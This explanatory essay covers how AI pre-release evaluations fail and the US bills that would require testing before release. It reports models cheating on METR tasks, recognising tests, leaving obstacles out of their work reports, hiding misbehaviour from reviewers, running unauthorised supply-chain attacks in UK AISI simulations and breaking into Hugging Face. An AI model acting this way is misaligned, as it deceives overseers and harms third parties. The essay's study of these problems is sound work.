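
Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may give too low an estimate of the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as equivalent to days of skilled programming. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

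METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but its reliance on OpenAI's scores makes it less independent than a reader might expect from an outside test.

Other models besides Sol have cheated on tests. According to OpenAI's guidance, METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. METR believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different results from the same model.

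### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 by telling it, in effect, that a high score might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly. The model still answered every question correctly in two sets of questions and 99.6% in a third. But Apollo found at least moderate signs of awareness of being tested in the written reasoning for 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI calls the behaviour reassuring but warns against reading too much into it. The 52% applies to a test with an unusually obvious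 cue, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The earlier model could already underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. That experiment shows the model can hide its abilities, but not that it does so on its own initiative.

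If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests provide evidence, and the upper bound from the sampling calculation becomes 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). With 10,000 clean tests and *a* at 52%, the bound roughly doubles, from 0.03% to 0.06%. At 99% it is 3%. If the model recognises every test, running more of them adds no evidence. This calculation assumes the worst case, because a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, as GPT-5.5's correct answers suggest.

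Evaluators can read the model's reasoning, as METR and Apollo have done with OpenAI's models since GPT-5, and compare its behaviour with and without a cue that gives the test away. White-box methods might detect awareness of the test that the model doesn't write down, though they are still unreliable. Evaluators can also make the setting more realistic, but this is hard to do well. When UK AISI put an AI agent in an isolated part of its research system, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

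METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR about it, because this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore come from a model that behaves better or from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR doesn't think ordinary pre-release testing can distinguish between the two, and says that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

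Researchers disagree about how serious this already is. OpenAI's Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any long-term goal. Both could be right, since Selsam was describing a trend.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

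Despite these problems, tests do find things that developers and the public need to know. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI gave it a security-testing job in a simulated environment with no access to live systems, and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its job in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol completed them in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

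UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet, so vague instructions can't fully explain its behaviour. It often asked permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

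These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, but both could be accurate because ordinary coding and a hacking exercise give a model different opportunities to exceed its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within scope. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. A more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it starts, but UK AISI found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's comparison could have concluded that Astra was safer in every respect.

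The 29.2% figure comes from an artificial setting with the normal safeguards off, so it does not estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. UK AISI named the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation, and concluded only that it was "possible" that the model could attempt such an attack outside a simulation. That is still a useful warning, and it came from studying earlier incidents. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI considers information from past incidents valuable for designing such tests, but that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains unsolved.

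### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A test result can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In some internal tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

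OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is good evidence that its tests can detect problems and that the company will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. Outsiders still can't tell how poor a test result has to be to stop a release. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original news report didn't name the evaluations.

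OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this area and only slightly worse than GPT-6, but readers can't check this without all three models' scores.

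A pass that follows a failure deserves extra scrutiny. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer tries three such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 49%. The developer may also have trained the new version on situations so similar to the test that it improved only on those. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did either. A second test that the developer hadn't seen would help rule out both explanations.

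### Finding an ability and failing to find one

One genuine success shows that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with more attempts, a better harness or a larger budget. For example, if a model solves a task in one attempt out of 20 on average, a tester who makes ten attempts will see only failures about 60% of the time.

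OpenAI applied this distinction to GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it determined that Astra *might* reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical", and without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Further investigation produced working attacks on a web browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI then concluded that Astra had reached the level. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of Irregular's separate tests. That result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding or show that the model can't solve those challenges.

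Experts can also be wrong about what a model can't do. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

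UK AISI described these results as the models' minimum abilities, but the results also depended on favourable conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Testers can therefore be confident that the models can carry out such an attack in this simulation, but much less confident about how they would fare against a real company.

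The best evidence that a model lacks an ability is probably its failure at easier tasks. If it can't complete the first steps of an attack even with good tools, a large budget and no refusals, it is unlikely to manage the whole attack. A failure is weaker evidence the closer the model comes to succeeding.

### What a test report should contain

In its May guidance, OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it compares with other models. A test of ability should use whatever setup brings out the model's best performance. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that the expected attackers could realistically make. A fair comparison gives every model the same tasks and budget.

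| What to report | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The claim | Whether the test was suitable for the conclusion |
| The tasks | Which abilities or failures the test could reveal |
| The system, including its tools, harness and safeguards | Whether users get the same thing |
| The budget, including attempts, tokens, time and cost | Whether more effort might have changed the result |
| The elicitation methods | How hard the tester tried |
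| Checks for misleading results | Whether the score reflects what the model can do |

The problems in the last item affect scores in different ways. Cheating raises a score, and so does contamination, where the model had already seen the answers or could look them up. Refusals and deliberate underperformance lower it, and a broken task can raise or lower it. The report should state how many cases of each problem the tester found and how they affected the score.

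The guidance explicitly leaves open how to test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. It therefore gives little help with testing whether an assistant is slanted, or with judging how far UK AISI's results on unauthorised attacks apply elsewhere.

Independent evaluators also want reports to describe the conditions they worked under. The AEF-1 standard includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. This matters partly because evaluators can have little time and limited control over publication. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve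 its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

A useful report on the slanted assistant might state that the testers asked the deployed system 10,000 varied questions about the developer's products and lawsuits, and that the graders found none of its answers slanted. It would add that the graders caught 80% of the slanted answers the testers planted as a check. The upper bound on the rate of slanted answers would then be 3/(10,000 × 0.8), or about 0.04%. If the model hadn't recognised the test, this would be strong evidence against a slant in one of every thousand answers. The bound would apply only to similar questions and to the version tested.

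## Whether a model should have to pass tests before mass release

After a model has been tested, somebody has to decide whether the public may use it. In the United States the developer decides, however bad the results are. A release requirement would forbid the developer to offer the model to the public until it had passed specified tests. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Developers don't bear the full cost when a model fails.
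2. Harm after mass release is hard to reverse.
3. Tests can separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones.
4. A regulator can run the tests in time.

### Testing the premises

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $1 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion and the courts took all of it, its expected loss would be only $200 million. A release that earned $500 million would therefore be worth the risk to the company, even though it would leave everyone else with an expected loss of $800 million, not counting what users gain.

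Companies have their own reasons to be careful because failures drive away customers, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after planning to launch it. But a careful company can fall behind a careless one, and Anthropic gave this reason for weakening its pause pledge. The case for required tests is therefore strongest for rare disasters and when competition is close.

Whether harm can be reversed depends on the harm and on the kind of release. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so a mistake in a hosted model can be short-lived. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo a cyberattack, though. Nobody can recall published weights, so a testing requirement could reasonably be stricter for open-weight models.

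The premise about tests is currently the weakest. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security + Technology, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development), or models' abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Supporters can answer that required tests only have to improve on the developer's unaided judgement. UK AISI's simulations, for example, revealed unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's coding tests gave little reason to expect. But nobody has settled what rate of such attacks, in a simulation with the safeguards off, should prevent a model's public release.

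A regulator also needs enough staff. CAISI, the American testing institute, gets about $15 million a year, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Khan thinks the main shortage would be experts rather than computing power, since AI companies can pay experts far more and testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

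The number of reviews is manageable if the rule covers only new frontier models. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every two months and a review took one team a month, three teams could handle all 30 reviews a year. Reviewing every update as well would take many more teams, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in about a year.

Even if all four premises hold, the harm prevented has to outweigh the cost of delays and mistaken refusals. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose one model in 50 would cause $20 billion of harm, and the required tests would stop half of the dangerous models that developers would otherwise release. The benefit is then 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $200 million per model reviewed, and the requirement is worthwhile if it costs less than that per model.

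### From a 2023 proposal to the bills of 2026

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early, detailed case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that such abilities can spread quickly. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

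In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a testing programme before releasing advanced AI systems, but would not require the systems to pass. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join the programme, run by the Department of Energy, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as prohibiting deployment until a model met "required safety criteria", but the bill's text contains no such criteria.

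The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence that Congress could use to write later rules. The Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards and licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, supports the bill partly because it would make the government more aware of a fast-changing field.

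OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 also makes testing compulsory and leaves the release decision to the developer. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest whenever CAISI was overloaded. She suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a time-limited extension instead.

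That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes published safety plans, a report due by the day of release, and licensed outside auditors, but no approval step. Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reports that the sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and that its rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act.

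| Proposal | Status | Who examines the model or developer | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Department of Energy | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal, June 2026 | CAISI, plus outside assessors | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026; since split up | Licensed private organisations | No approval step, but courts could order violators to comply |
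| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, reported November 2026 | The developer and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 2026 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

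The American AI Security Act comes closest to a release requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model's potential for cyberattacks and weapons, and could take 30 more. The bill would also allow release if the government missed its deadline. Its effect would depend partly on when the review period began. If it began before the developer had supplied its documents, the developer could use up the time by supplying them slowly.

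Anthropic has narrowed its proposal. According to Khan, its June framework called for testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would have let the government block or reverse deployments that failed. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the later draft bill would let the government act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

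In September, Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by December there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

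### The comparison with drug approval

In most countries a company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown a regulator that the medicine is safe and effective enough. Supporters of a release requirement argue that an AI model used by hundreds of millions of people should face a test at least as strict. The comparison is a persuasive argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it is much less helpful for deciding what should count as proof.

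An AI system can change after it is tested, unlike a drug, which is sold with the same formula used in its trial. A developer can change a model's system prompt overnight or connect the model to new tools. A regulator would therefore have to approve a particular deployed system and decide which changes require a new test. OpenAI's blueprint calls for retesting thresholds but doesn't define them.

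Regulators also approve a drug for a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. Approving language models this way could work for a medical assistant with a narrow job, but it would work poorly for a general assistant. The same general assistant may help one person with a tax return and another with a cyberattack, and its most dangerous uses are ones the developer never intended.

Drug trials and AI safety tests differ most in their endpoints, the outcomes they measure. Karnofsky (2024) notes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that drug approval generally requires studies of predefined indicators of health, covering both benefits and side effects. A drug trial can count heart attacks among patients, but nobody can run a trial that counts biological attacks. AI testers instead measure a precursor, such as a model's answers to questions about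 pathogens, and have to guess how it relates to real harm.

Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, and under the draft *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), licensed assessors would do the same for catastrophic risk. The patient who takes a drug usually gets the benefits and bears the risks, but a model may benefit its users while the victims of an attack may never have used it. Someone still has to decide how large a benefit to users justifies a risk to other people, because tests can't determine that.

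### Small developers and capture by large ones

A compulsory test costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs OpenAI. The bills try to avoid this with high thresholds. The Great American AI Act draft reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue. Trahan's office says the draft would also spare start-ups and open-source developers a California rule on disclosing training data.

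Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leaders. How much that matters depends on the threshold and on who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) uses a threshold based on computing power, and counts both the original training run and later modifications toward it. Under a literal reading, a start-up that lightly adapted a very large open-weight model could be treated as having its own "frontier model", though its revenue would be too low to trigger the heaviest duties. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could also fall below the threshold.

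Large developers could also shape the tests to suit themselves, a problem known as regulatory capture. OpenAI's blueprint has CAISI develop measures of self-improvement with the companies it would assess. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, which gives the companies more lasting influence than they would get from the wording of the law. CAISI can't exclude the companies, because they have much of the expertise and it will probably have to recruit from them. Khan's remedies are published methods, independent validation, final authorship by the public body, and rules on conflicts of interest. She also suggests that because there are so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a private industry of assessors.

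### Delay, foreign models and the White House's reasons

A review of 30 to 60 days keeps useful models from the public, including people who would use them to repair software. CAISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones, so a 60-day wait would use up a quarter to a third of that lead. But if every American release came two months later, the lead in public products would shrink by two months only once, not with each new model. Developers could keep training the next model during the review.

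A national rule also can't control what people download from abroad. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill treats publishing an open-source system as deployment, but a Chinese company could release the weights in China and ignore an American fine. The objection is weaker for the most capable models, which have mostly been American, so at first there is no foreign equivalent to download.

The Trump administration rejects compulsory rules mainly on grounds of competition. Associated Press reports that Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves and objected to anything that could hinder the industry, which he sees as critical to global competition and a driver of the stock market. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*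 (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its March 2026 legislative framework.

Competition is a good reason to keep reviews short and limit them to the leading models, but a weaker reason to have no compulsory review, since the government could test a model while the developer prepared its launch. The stock market argument is a weak answer to the supporters' first premise, because shareholders can profit from a release whose risks fall on other people. Broadband Breakfast also reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this estimate does not measure the cost of testing models before release.

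Trump's opposition matters because he can veto bills, even though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. A release requirement that Trump opposed would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The bills introduced so far will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

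### Setting rules before the science is ready

Karnofsky argued in December 2024 that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. The risks are broader and vaguer than those of a nuclear power plant, where regulators concentrate on damage to the reactor core. Solid evidence about a dangerous ability may also be impossible to get until a model has that ability. Waiting for mature methods could therefore mean halting AI or leaving it unregulated for decades, and he found neither option appealing or realistic.

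He recommended adopting imperfect rules early and revising them often, as software companies do. His examples were "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards if tests find a certain ability. He wanted critics to focus less on the lack of rigour in early versions and more on how often companies revised them and whether they resolved the questions left open.

On this view, enacting a fixed pass mark now would probably be a mistake, because it might block harmless models or certify dangerous ones that had passed an outdated test. But a company that can revise its commitments can also weaken them. Since Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic has dropped the unconditional form of its pledge to pause, and other developers have weakened theirs.

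A law could require models to be tested but leave the tests open to revision. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing any testing method into statute. A public agency would revise tests more slowly than a company would, because American agencies must normally publish a proposed binding rule, take comments and give reasons for the change. Khan thinks this process protects against capture and is something companies can plan around. An agency could start by requiring tests and publishing the results, then add a pass mark for each danger once testers agreed on how to measure it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill follows roughly this order.

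### Harm before release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. A requirement to pass tests before public release would not have applied to the unreleased model, and the attack came from OpenAI's own test rather than from public use of a model. Such a requirement might lead to more of these accidents, because developers would have to run more hacking tests.

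**Training** is the earliest point at which a rule could apply. Regulators can use computing power as the threshold because developers know roughly how much they will need before they start. No finished model exists at that stage, so a regulator could check only the plans and security, and perhaps require tests of checkpoints during training. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts anyone taking steps to start a large training run as a developer who must join its programme, but its ban covers only access outside the developer's custody.

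Requiring tests before internal use, rather than before mass release, would better address the risk that a company's own agents cause harm. For example, a developer might have to test a model before giving it access to company code or the internet. The Great American AI Act draft takes a softer approach and would require companies to explain how they decide on internal deployment. Neither rule would fully solve the Hugging Face problem, because the first hacking test has to take place before the model has passed one. Before that test, developers can show that the test environment will contain the model. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

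Two proposed bills would also let the government intervene when a model is dangerous, whether or not the public has access to it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models and let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so.

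Neither power would have done much in July. OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible about a week after the attack had ended, too late for a shutdown order to stop it. The damage was also far below what the bills count as a catastrophe. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is broader than its emergency powers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, interprets the duty as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if no harm follows.

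### Releasing a model in stages

A developer could also release a model to a small group first and widen access if nothing went wrong. If a model fails badly in one answer per million, a test of 10,000 questions will almost certainly miss this, but 100,000 early users who each ask 100 questions will run into about ten failures. Real use also produces situations testers wouldn't have thought of.

Staged release catches a problem only if someone looks for it. OpenAI gave its flattering version of GPT-4o to a small share of users first, and they liked it, so the trial did not expose the problem. Early users also bear the risk, which may be tolerable for bad advice but not for help with a biological weapon. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer release the model in stages. A regulator could combine testing with staged release by requiring tests for the gravest dangers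 before any outsider gets access, and reports on more ordinary faults at each stage.

### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Under liability, the government lets developers release any model they like but makes them pay for the harm it causes. This requires no agreed test, and it covers dangers that regulators didn't foresee. Several proposals in Congress would extend liability, including two that, according to Crowell & Moring, would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into systems.

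States have already sued OpenAI over released products. Florida alleges in its suit that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state also alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is different because it concerns conduct before release. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests. He claims that this made OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety. OpenAI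 replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked openly to understand and address the problem.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says that the 80 incidents in the complaint are cases of lost control that OpenAI reported to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

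California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. A court could count violations in different ways, but if it treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state's other demands matter more. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Engadget reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. If California wins, a court could therefore make OpenAI do much of what a containment rule would require of all companies.

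The order would still come long after the attack. California sued four months later, and a trial could take years. Liability also deters least when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns, which is when supporters most want a release requirement. OpenAI's blueprint relies on disclosure and liability because CAISI couldn't block a release, and Khan makes the related point that paying compensation after a biological attack doesn't undo it.

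Lawsuits also depend on evidence, and Bonta complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. Compulsory tests and incident reports would give courts more evidence, provided that passing a test counted only as evidence of care and did not grant immunity. The Great American AI Act draft preserves product liability claims against developers but protects licensed auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have audited, which removes one of the penalties that might discourage lenient audits.

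Liability may be a better remedy than pre-release tests for an assistant that slants one relevant answer in a thousand towards its developer, since most of the federal proposals concentrate on catastrophes. California's Unfair Competition Law covers fraudulent business practices, and a company that advertised an impartial assistant while secretly slanting its answers might well break that law. The state would first have to discover the slant and prove that the company knew about it.
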